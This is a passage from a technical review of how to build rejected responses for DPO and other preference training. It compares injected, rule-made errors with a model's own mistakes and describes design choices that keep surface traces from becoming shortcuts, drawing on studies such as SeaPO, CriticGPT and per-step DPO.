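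The model sometimes wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the wrong step. It is unclear how often this happened. In the paper's results, this accounts for 25% of Qwen2.5's failed corrections in multiplication, which would be 15 of every 100 natural errors. According to the paper's discussion, the model almost always repeated the step when it recognized an error without correcting it, which would be closer to 38 of every 100.

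Accuracy on whole problems rose by less than five points on multiplication, though Qwen2.5 had little room to improve because it already solved 92% after ordinary training. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 gained roughly ten points and gemma-3 gained nothing. Self-correction probably doesn't explain all of Qwen2.5's Sudoku gain, because a model that recognizes 8% of its errors can fix at most eight problems in 100 unless it notices some errors later. The injected errors may also have helped the model choose better moves in the first place.

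### Errors of the same form in different places

The obvious explanation for the drop would be that the injected errors were unrealistic, so the researchers tested how well their multiplication rules matched the models' mistakes. They collected 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and applied the rules 10,000 times at each step where the model had gone wrong. The rules reproduced the exact wrong step at least once for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors, 99.0% of gemma-3's and 96.0% of Llama-3.2's.

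This match is weaker than it sounds, because 10,000 attempts at one step will produce almost any small change. For example, in steps other than additions, the rules replace two neighbouring digits 40% of the time. A five-digit result has four places to do this and 100 possible replacements, so a particular change has a probability of 0.4 × 1/4 × 1/100 = 0.001 and should appear about ten times. During training, the model would see far fewer than 10,000 versions of the same step.

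A second measure is more convincing. For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors and 30% of gemma-3's, the rules had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact wrong step. Only carrying errors can be that likely given how often each rule is used, so these two models made many of the slips that the rules imitate most often. Qwen2.5's errors matched the rules more closely, and it also recognized far more of its natural errors. That fits the idea that realistic frequencies help, but two models aren't enough to establish it.

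Where an error occurs may matter as much as its form. Suppose a model checks each step by redoing the calculation and flags the step if it gets a different result. It will catch an injected error in any sum it can do. But its natural errors are in the sums it gets wrong, and if it makes the same mistake when checking, it will accept the wrong step. Such a model could catch every injected error and none of its own, even if both kinds had the same form. This would also explain why it repeats a wrong step after announcing a mistake.

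Sudoku was meant to rule out this explanation, since checking a move is much easier than finding one. Half of the injected errors were invalid moves, and half were moves in cells where more than one number was still possible. Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of injected errors overall, so it must have caught at least about 88% of each kind. But the researchers measured how closely injected errors matched natural ones only for multiplication, so the largest drop in the study, on Sudoku, comes from the task where the injected errors could have been least realistic.

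### What the result means for preference training

The study shows that a model can learn to handle injected errors almost perfectly and still miss natural errors of much the same form. Developers therefore shouldn't treat a high score on new injected errors as evidence that a model makes fewer mistakes.

Wu and colleagues' result doesn't show that DPO on injected errors fails. They trained models to detect an error after writing it, whereas DPO lowers the error's probability relative to the correct step's before either is written. A model could get better at choosing the correct step without learning to detect its mistakes afterwards. Each DPO pair also contains a correct answer, which can help on a hard step even if the model would never make the injected error paired with it. Wu and colleagues also used small models and two artificial tasks.

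Early attempts to avoid the problem by asking language models to insert mistakes went badly, because the models often pointed out the mistake in the text or wrote implausible ones. Xu and colleagues had more success with specified types of edits to single steps.

### Judges trained on edited descriptions

There is also evidence that this training carries over. Training on random digits and errors of specified types improved scores on ordinary mathematics tests. Detectors trained on mutated code found some real bugs, and classifiers trained on swapped names caught real errors in news summaries. A newer study directly compares performance on generated errors with performance on human preferences.

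In *Learning to Prefer Reliably*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge descriptions of emotions. Given a video and two descriptions of a person's emotional state, the model has to choose the description that people preferred. They trained on 1,618 pairs with human labels and added 2,908 pairs with generated errors.

For each error, the language model Qwen3-30B received the preferred description and chose a phrase to change or remove. A program edited only that phrase and checked the result. Qwen3-30B then confirmed that the edit had produced the intended type of error. In one example, "criticism or concern" became "empathy or reassurance". Other edits exaggerated or weakened an emotion, contradicted something visible or audible in the video, or removed a piece of evidence.

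Each judge went through supervised training and then DPO. The responses in the DPO pairs were only the labels for the first and second description, so the results are evidence about judging text rather than writing it. The table shows weighted F1 scores for judges trained on human-labelled pairs alone and for judges trained on both kinds of pair.

| Judge | New generated errors | Human-labelled validation pairs | Official test |
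|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-2.6-8B | 69.1 → 86.1 | 60.7 → 73.9 | 76.4 → 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 72.5 → 76.9 | 77.3 → 78.3 | 76.5 → 76.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 75.0 → 83.9 | 77.8 → 79.0 | 78.2 → 79.4 |

On average, adding the generated pairs raised scores by 10.1 points on new generated errors, 5.2 points on the validation pairs and 0.4 points on the official test. The test has 894 pairs, so chance could explain a difference of about a point. MiniCPM's gain on the validation pairs is too large to be chance, but it disappeared on the test.

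Even the small gains may not come from the errors themselves. The judges trained on both kinds of pair saw 2.8 times as many pairs, and a fair comparison would have given the other judges the same number of extra human-labelled pairs. After the generated pairs were added to its training, MiniCPM also chose the same description 76% of the time when the order was swapped, up from 53%. Part of its improvement on generated errors could therefore come from being less sensitive to order instead of understanding emotions better.

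### Critics trained on inserted bugs

OpenAI had earlier found stronger evidence that training on inserted errors can help a model catch natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors tested their bugs on an existing critic and tried to create bugs that it missed at least one time in three.

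The contractors then ranked several reviews of the altered code. A reward model learned from these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write reviews that scored well. The inserted bug therefore served mainly as a known problem for the contractors to look for, not as a rejected response. Knowing about the bug helped them tell a good review from one that merely sounded good.

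On code with natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's at the same rate. When the researchers trained a critic only on reviews of unaltered code, it did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs. GPT-4 judged this test, and the researchers did not repeat it with human judges. They attribute the drop to a worse reward model, because contractors agreed less about reviews when they had no known bug to refer to.

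Training on inserted bugs carried over only partly to natural ones. Compared with ChatGPT, the critic without an added search procedure did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Inserted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to find.

They also looked for surface traces by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers did poorly, but larger ones did better. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The critics must therefore have used more than the clues the classifier had learned, which is good evidence of a real skill.

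These results come from bugs that people had worked to make difficult, so they support inserting errors in general more than they support corrupting answers with fixed rules.

### Why a model's own mistakes make useful negatives

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, explain what a model can gain from its own wrong solutions. Their explanation uses two quantities. Q is the probability of reaching the correct answer from a partial solution, which one can estimate by having a model finish the solution many times. The advantage of a step is the change it makes to Q:

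$$A(s_i)=Q(s_1,\dots,s_i)-Q(s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model starts by correctly calculating Natalia's sales in May as 48/2 = 24 in 75% of its attempts, and 95% of those attempts succeed. In the other 25%, it starts with 48 × 2 = 96, and 2% succeed. Its overall chance of success is about 0.72, so the correct step has an advantage of 0.23 and the incorrect step has an advantage of −0.70.

Replacing the wrong multiplication with the correct step raises accuracy by about 23 points. An injected error such as 48/2 = 26 might have an equally bad advantage, but preventing it gains almost nothing if the model rarely makes it. The best negatives are therefore steps that the model often writes and rarely recovers from. A rule can easily produce errors that are hard to recover from, but it can't be used to select the common ones without information about the model.

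Setlur and colleagues prove a link between this idea and DPO. In their ideal pairs, both responses share all the steps before the choice, the model itself writes the rejected step, and the chosen step is more likely to be one with a high advantage. The best model under the DPO loss is then the same as the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(s_i\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\exp\!\big(A(s_i)/\beta\big)\right]$$

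This is a form of reinforcement learning in which steps with a higher advantage count for more.

Their experiments use a simpler version. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on 8,000 to 128,000 problems written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each problem, they took eight wrong solutions from the trained model and cut each one after the first step from which the model could no longer be expected to recover. They used the cut solution as the rejected response and the original correct solution as the chosen one.

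This "per-step DPO" worked as well as supervised training on eight times as many problems, but adding data reduced errors only slowly in these experiments. The error rate under supervised training fell roughly in proportion to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the number of training problems, so eight times the data means about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH.

When the researchers paired whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones from the model itself, DPO did no better than supervised training on MATH. It mainly improved the later steps, after the critical choices. The benefit seems to come from combining the model's own errors with information about where a solution went wrong.

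The model's earlier training also matters. In a small experiment, the model had to write the path between two points in a star-shaped graph, where only the first step away from the centre is hard. Per-step DPO greatly reduced test errors when it started from a model that had trained for a short time, but brought no improvement when the model had trained long enough to memorize the answers. That model's samples relied on the memorized pattern, so they were misleading about which steps were good.

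Estimates like Q can also label steps for a verifier, a model that checks solutions step by step. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a verifier on such labels with reinforcement learning and tests it on ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions in which people marked the first error. It clearly beat verifiers trained by supervised learning or only on whether the final answer was right. *StepWiser* does not compare it with a verifier trained on injected errors.

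*SPC* (2025) combines the two approaches. One model inserts wrong steps and another learns to criticize them. An altered step counts as wrong only if a solver succeeds at least 75% of the time after the original step and never after the altered one. This test removes harmless edits and errors the solver easily repairs, but it doesn't favour the errors a model would make by itself.

### Comparing sources of rejected responses

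In other experiments, too, natural errors were not always good negatives. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) reports that DPO on whole solutions lowered the GSM8K scores of three of the four models tested. One score fell from 88.3 to 27.3, which suggests a failed training run. DPO on single steps raised all four scores, by 0.1 to 1.9 points. But Xu and colleagues got most of their gain on MATH from whole-solution pairs.

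Choosing which wrong solutions to train on can also help. In *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), a verifier selected the more informative ones for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. DPO on random pairs lowered the model's MATH score from 76.2 to 75.3 and raised its GSM8K score from 83.4 to 84.0. With the selected pairs, the scores were 77.7 and 86.2. The reported margins of error are at most 0.5 points, so the selection probably did improve the scores.

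Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, compared sampled errors with errors from models trained to produce them. They started from three models already trained with reinforcement learning and used each model's own correct solutions as chosen responses. The rejected responses came from ordinary sampling, a generator trained with a language model as judge, or a generator rewarded for wrong final answers with convincing reasoning.

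The paper's averages divide the sum of seven test scores by eight, so the table uses corrected averages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO, sampled errors | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO, judge-trained generator | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| DPO, convincing errors | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Training on convincing errors gave the best results for all three models, even though the same Qwen-based generator wrote the errors for every model. This counts against the view that negatives must come from the model being trained. But the gains over reinforcement learning alone are only 0.3 to 0.6 points, well short of the 2.03% in the abstract.

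The low scores for sampled errors are also due in large part to one test, GPQA. After training on these errors, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama both scored 21.21% on it, below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options, perhaps because the grader couldn't parse some of their answers. Without GPQA, Llama would score higher with sampled errors (28.5) than with convincing ones (27.8).

None of these comparisons includes rule-made errors. No published experiment seems to have compared rule-made, model-written and on-policy errors while using the same correct answers, number of pairs and training budget. The closest results conflict. Xu and colleagues found that in mathematics, edited steps alone worked about as well as sampled solutions alone, while in translation, natural rejected responses clearly beat copies damaged by deleting and swapping words.

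## Design choices that reduce shortcuts

The table lists six ways to build pairs with corruption rules so that surface traces are less useful to the model. None removes every trace, and for some the only evidence comes from classifiers or reward models.

| Choice | Main cost | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Match error types to their natural frequency | Someone has to classify real errors | Preference training, with mixed results |
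| Vary rules and positions | More rules to write and check | Preference training and classification for rules; none found for positions |
| Match length and format | Rewriting or discarding pairs | Preference training, mostly indirect |
| Apply answer-preserving edits to chosen answers | Risk of damaging correct answers | Reward models and classification |
| Drop pairs that a response-only baseline solves | Lost data, including useful errors | Classification |
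| Mix in sampled negatives | Generating and checking answers | Preference training |

### Matching error types

To make the injected errors resemble the model's own, developers can sort a sample of its wrong answers by type and apply each rule about as often as the matching type of error occurs. A sample of 200 wrong answers is enough for a rough estimate, since the standard error for a type that makes up 20% of them is about three percentage points.

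There is little evidence that closely matching the frequencies of natural errors improves preference training. In RISE, a random mix of errors did slightly better than one dominated by calculation errors, the most common natural type.

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of which errors to inject. The model being trained rewrote preferred answers from UltraFeedback to add errors of three types: correctness (wrong facts or calculations), logic (such as contradictions) and hallucination (invented facts). Because a model wrote the errors, the results apply only indirectly to fixed rules. The main training method was KTO, which needs no matched pairs. DPO on the same data gave a similar average score (69.4, compared with 70.2 for KTO).

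The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The TruthfulQA column shows the share of questions for which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

| Injected errors | MATH | GSM8K | BBH | TruthfulQA | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.2 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 |
| No type specified | 56.6 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Logic | 54.5 | 71.8 | 65.2 | 59.5 | 69.1 |
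| Correctness | 54.7 | 69.6 | 65.4 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| Hallucination | 53.7 | 74.4 | 66.7 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
| Logic and correctness | 52.9 | 79.8 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| Logic and hallucination | 52.5 | 77.5 | 67.4 | 62.8 | 70.7 |
| Correctness and hallucination | 53.9 | 75.7 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 70.2 |
| All three, in separate answers | 56.5 | 75.4 | 67.0 | 60.2 | 70.2 |
| All three, in the same answer | 55.8 | 79.5 | 70.4 | 50.2 | 69.1 |

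Rao and colleagues conclude that injecting the errors most common in a task improves performance on it. Their results support this on TruthfulQA, where hallucination errors did best among the single types, but not on GSM8K, where correctness errors gave the lowest score in the table, below the untrained model. On MATH, specifying no error type worked best.

The evidence for mixing corruption types is stronger, since all five mixes beat all three single types on GSM8K and BBH. The averages are less informative because they include two TruthfulQA scores, which account for about 70% of the gain from mixing all three types in separate answers. The table seems to show one training run per row, so small differences may not mean much.

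### How severe the errors should be

Rao and colleagues also varied the severity of the errors without specifying their type. The levels were minor (few errors), moderate (a medium number), major (many), and critical (an almost entirely wrong answer). The last column shows how a larger model, which was told to ignore factual errors, rated the form of the rejected answers, such as their fluency and organization. UltraFeedback's own rejected answers scored 6.87.

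| Severity | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of seven scores | Form of the rejected answers (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 | |
| Minor | 57.3 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 66.4 | 7.30 |
| Moderate | 56.7 | 67.6 | 52.3 | 67.4 | 7.05 |
| Major | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 | 6.51 |
| Critical | 53.3 | 62.1 | 45.7 | 64.4 | 3.46 |

Critical errors raised the average by only 0.1 points. This may be because they are badly written, so a model can reject them without checking any facts. They did change the model, though, since its score rose by 6.1 points on MATH and fell by 10.4 on GSM8K.

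A corruption rule doesn't necessarily need to change many digits, even though major errors gave the best average. A model told to add a minor error may fail to add one, which leaves the rejected answer correct. A larger model found logic errors in 45,815 of the typed answers. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts, which suggests that more than a quarter of the edits failed or were too subtle for the larger model to detect. Small errors made by a rule should have this problem less often, because a program can check that a changed digit makes the answer wrong.

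### A gain in truthfulness and a loss in reasoning

For Llama3-8B, the mix of all three error types raised the TruthfulQA score from 36.2 to 55.0, while GSM8K fell from 75.1 to 72.2 and BBH from 68.5 to 62.9. The average rose from 57.3 to 60.9, but without the two TruthfulQA scores it would have fallen from 62.6 to 61.0.

A shortcut could explain this pattern, but the pattern does not prove one. The TruthfulQA score depends on the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten answers, so a model could improve its score by disfavouring statements that resemble the injected errors, without reasoning better. But the model may also have learned to avoid falsehoods and lost some reasoning ability for another reason. Rao and colleagues observed that hallucination errors often went with noticeably shorter outputs, and short answers can reduce accuracy on problems that need several steps.

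KTO is probably not the cause of Llama's lower scores, because training with UltraFeedback's own rejected answers left GSM8K at 75.3 and BBH at 67.6. Injected errors don't lower scores in every model either, since Qwen2.5-14B improved by about five points on each benchmark. Scoring correct answers that contain edits of the same form, one of the four tests for shortcuts, would help show what Llama had learned.

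### Varying rules and positions

If every corruption changes a number, a model can do well by checking only numbers. Using several rules makes this harder. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studied the problem in classification. Counterfactually augmented data are examples that people have edited slightly to change the correct label. For instance, if a picture's description says that children are eating pizza, changing the statement "the children are eating" to "the children are drinking" makes it contradict the description instead of being supported by it.

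Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples. Some sets had only unedited examples, and others had originals and their edited copies. They then tested the model on different kinds of edit.

| Training examples | Accuracy on replaced words | Accuracy on insertions | Accuracy on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
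| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training only on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered accuracy on negations by 14 points. This happened because anything left unedited appears equally often with both labels. If the edits change only verbs, number words seem irrelevant, even though they can decide the answer in other examples. Similarly, DPO gets no training signal from the tokens that both responses share before the edit.

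Joshi and He increased accuracy on MNLI, a different dataset, by adding more kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed. This is good evidence for varying the rules, and the mixes in SeaPO suggest that variety also helps in preference training.

Making several kinds of edits does not always help. On MNLI, unedited data worked better than edited data when there were more than about 2,000 examples. In another comparison, edited data helped BERT slightly (60.2% against 59.7%) but hurt RoBERTa, a model with more pretraining (70.0% against 73.8%). The edits also strengthened the shortcut of treating negative words as a sign of contradiction. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found that edited data had no advantage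 over a similar amount of unedited data.

Freer edits may reduce shortcuts. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a model rewrote film reviews without keeping the changes minimal. Classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than those trained on human edits on most tests from other sources, but worse on human-edited test examples. In preference pairs, freer edits would also add differences unrelated to the intended error.

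The position of the error should vary for the same reason as the rules. If a program always corrupts the last calculation, both responses share all the earlier steps, and the model can rank every pair by checking the last line. Choosing the step at random adds almost no work, but no one seems to have tested the effect of position separately.

### Matching length and format

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a simple formula for how much a trace reveals. Suppose a detector looks for one feature, such as bullet points, and guesses when both responses have it or neither does. If the feature occurs in a share p_c of the chosen responses and p_r of the rejected ones, the detector's accuracy is

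$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If 70% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones contain bullets, a rule that picks the response with bullets, and guesses when both or neither have them, is right 65% of the time. Curci and colleagues derive the formula for this accuracy for independently written responses, but it also holds for edited copies because it depends only on the two percentages.

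Bullet points, for example, have to be equally common in chosen and rejected responses within each kind of task, not only across the whole dataset. Chosen responses might use more bullets than rejected ones in mathematics and fewer in code. The overall shares could then be equal, but a model can tell mathematics from code and use a different rule for each.

Rule-made pairs help limit shortcuts because both responses have the same author and mostly the same text. Developers can preserve this advantage by replacing numbers with others of the same length and balancing deletions with insertions. If a format difference is unavoidable, loss masking can exclude the affected tokens from the comparison.

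Curci and colleagues studied pairs in which a larger model always wrote the chosen response and a smaller one the rejected response. In one such dataset, the chosen response was longer 47.7% of the time, so length revealed almost nothing. DPO on data of this kind still did worse than on pairs from many models ranked by a judge. Formatting may be part of the reason. For GSM8K questions, a classifier that saw only formatting features, and not length, reached an AUROC of 83% on one dataset and 100% on another. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one.)

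The researchers didn't change the formatting and retrain, so these figures don't prove that the formatting caused the poor results. As an indirect test, they drew the responses from nine models instead of two. The average gain from DPO grew for three of the four trained models (for example, from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma2-2B) and fell slightly for Mistral-7B.

A developer can also check whether a pair differs in more than the intended quality. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) build each pair around one explicit standard. One judge scores how well a response meets that standard, and another scores its overall quality without seeing the standard. The researchers report that 20,000 such pairs worked better than 35,000 human-labelled ones on four benchmarks, although that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using two judges.

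### Editing the chosen answers too

Even when length and format match, the rejected response may be the only one a program has edited. Developers can remove this clue by making a harmless edit of the same form to the chosen response.

Suppose a shop has 30 apples, receives 20 more and sells 10. A corruption rule that swaps the terms of a calculation changes the result of 50 − 10 but not of 30 + 20.

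| Version | First step | Second step | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 + 20 = 50 | 50 − 10 = 40 | Yes |
| Harmless swap | 20 + 30 = 50 | 50 − 10 = 40 | Yes |
| Harmful swap | 30 + 20 = 50 | 10 − 50 = 40 | No |

An edit detector checks for swapped terms anywhere in a response. It picks the response with a swap as the rejected one, or picks at random if both have one. Every rejected response has a harmful swap, so the detector's accuracy falls as more chosen responses have a harmless one.

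| Chosen responses with a harmless swap | Pairs where only the rejected response has a swap | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, detecting an edit no longer helps a model rank the pairs correctly. The model has to distinguish a swapped sum from a swapped subtraction.

The fix creates a new trace, however, because swapped sums now occur only in chosen responses. Let s be the amount by which training changes the log-probability of an answer when its sum is swapped, and d the same for a swapped subtraction. The margin between the harmless and harmful versions is

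$$M=s-d$$

The loss falls if d decreases, as intended, but also if s increases, so the model may learn to prefer swapped sums.

A developer can counter this by training the model to treat the original and the harmless version as equally good. In DPO, that only requires adding the pair twice, with each version preferred once. As with two answers under opposite length limits, the combined loss is lowest at s = 0, where training favours neither version. The remaining way to widen the margin is to make the swapped subtraction less likely.

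Editing the chosen answer makes it diverge from the rejected one starting at the first number, so less shared text cancels in the DPO loss. A failed edit can also damage the answer the model is supposed to imitate. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of chosen responses affects DPO much more than the quality of rejected ones, so every edit meant to be harmless needs checking.

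The best evidence for this remedy comes from reward models. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model raise or lower one quality of an answer at a time, such as its factuality. They also added pairs labelled as ties, and compared three main ways of making them:

- an answer and a paraphrase of it
- the better answer and a version of the worse one rewritten to match its content
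- two answers placed under an unrelated question, where neither is useful

All of these methods worked better than training with the quality-changing edits alone. Paraphrases are the closest to answer-preserving edits, but unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. A reward model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 87.8 with unrelated questions, compared with 81.2 after training on the original pairs alone. The gain includes the effect of the quality-changing edits.

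Pairing the correct and corrupted answers with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie requires no edits to the answers. However, some rule-made errors are false under any question, such as 48/2 = 26. Labeling that a tie with 48/2 = 24 would teach the reward model to ignore false arithmetic. Unrelated questions are therefore safer for errors that depend on the prompt, such as a wrong name.

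Harmless edits also have a precedent in classification. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) trains on evidence with necessary information removed, which changes the label, and on evidence with an irrelevant sentence added, which leaves the label the same. No published experiment seems to have tested DPO when the only change is harmless edits to the chosen responses.

### Dropping pairs that are too easy

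Developers can also remove pairs that a response-only baseline solves. The idea comes from adversarial filtering, which removes examples that a simple classifier gets right too easily. In AFLite, a method used to build the pronoun test *WinoGrande* (2019), a language model first turns each example into a list of numbers. The program trains many linear classifiers on random parts of the data and tests each on the examples it did not train on. It then computes a score for each example:

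$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{\text{number of predictions}}$$

Examples with high scores are likely to contain a trace, so the program removes them. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) uses 20 classifiers and removes examples that score above 0.8. If ten of those classifiers test a pair and nine are right, the pair scores 0.9 and is removed. If the pair had no usable trace and each prediction were an independent coin toss, it would be removed only about 1% of the time.

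The method doesn't require anyone to identify the trace in advance. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that the method removed examples with previously unknown biases. But it uses up data. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 examples to train the language model and then discarded them.

Rule-made errors are a particular problem for this filter, because it would remove a useful pair if the classifier recognized that 48/2 = 26 is false. Even a linear classifier might recognize such errors if it uses a strong model's hidden vectors, since Ribeiro and colleagues found directions in such vectors that separated programs from their mutants. A safer baseline would use only features such as length, punctuation and leading zeros. If this baseline can identify the corrupted answer in nearly every pair, the developer should fix the corruption rule, because filtering would leave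 almost no data.

Related filters have worked for training models that score text. CoUDA discarded texts that were too obviously incoherent, and Srivastava and colleagues kept only new pairs that an earlier reward model got wrong or was unsure about. These filters removed easy examples in general because they weren't designed to isolate clues visible without the prompt. Filtering with a response-only baseline still needs to be tested in DPO.

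### Mixing in sampled negatives

Adding pairs with sampled errors makes a trace of the corruption rule less useful as a shortcut, because the trace no longer appears in every rejected response. If half the pairs are rule-made and all of their rejected responses contain a trace that occurs nowhere else, a detector that looks for the trace and guesses on the rest is right 75% of the time. The model can also keep learning from sampled errors after it has stopped learning from the edited pairs. In RISE, combining sampled solutions with edited steps worked better on MATH than using either alone.

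In the sampled pairs, both responses should come from the same model where possible, so that differences between models don't become another shortcut for identifying the rejected response. Someone also has to check that the rejected answer is wrong.

Mixing sources of rejected responses and matching length don't guarantee a good result, as *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* shows. It combines a small model's errors with constructed ones. On extracting conflicting statements, DPO lowered the F1 scores of three of four models, whereas supervised training raised all four by 28 to 34 points. The paper suggests that many pairs differed in only a few extracted items and so gave a weak signal. Taking the chosen answers from the benchmark's answer key instead of the small model may also have contributed, but the experiment didn't separate these causes.
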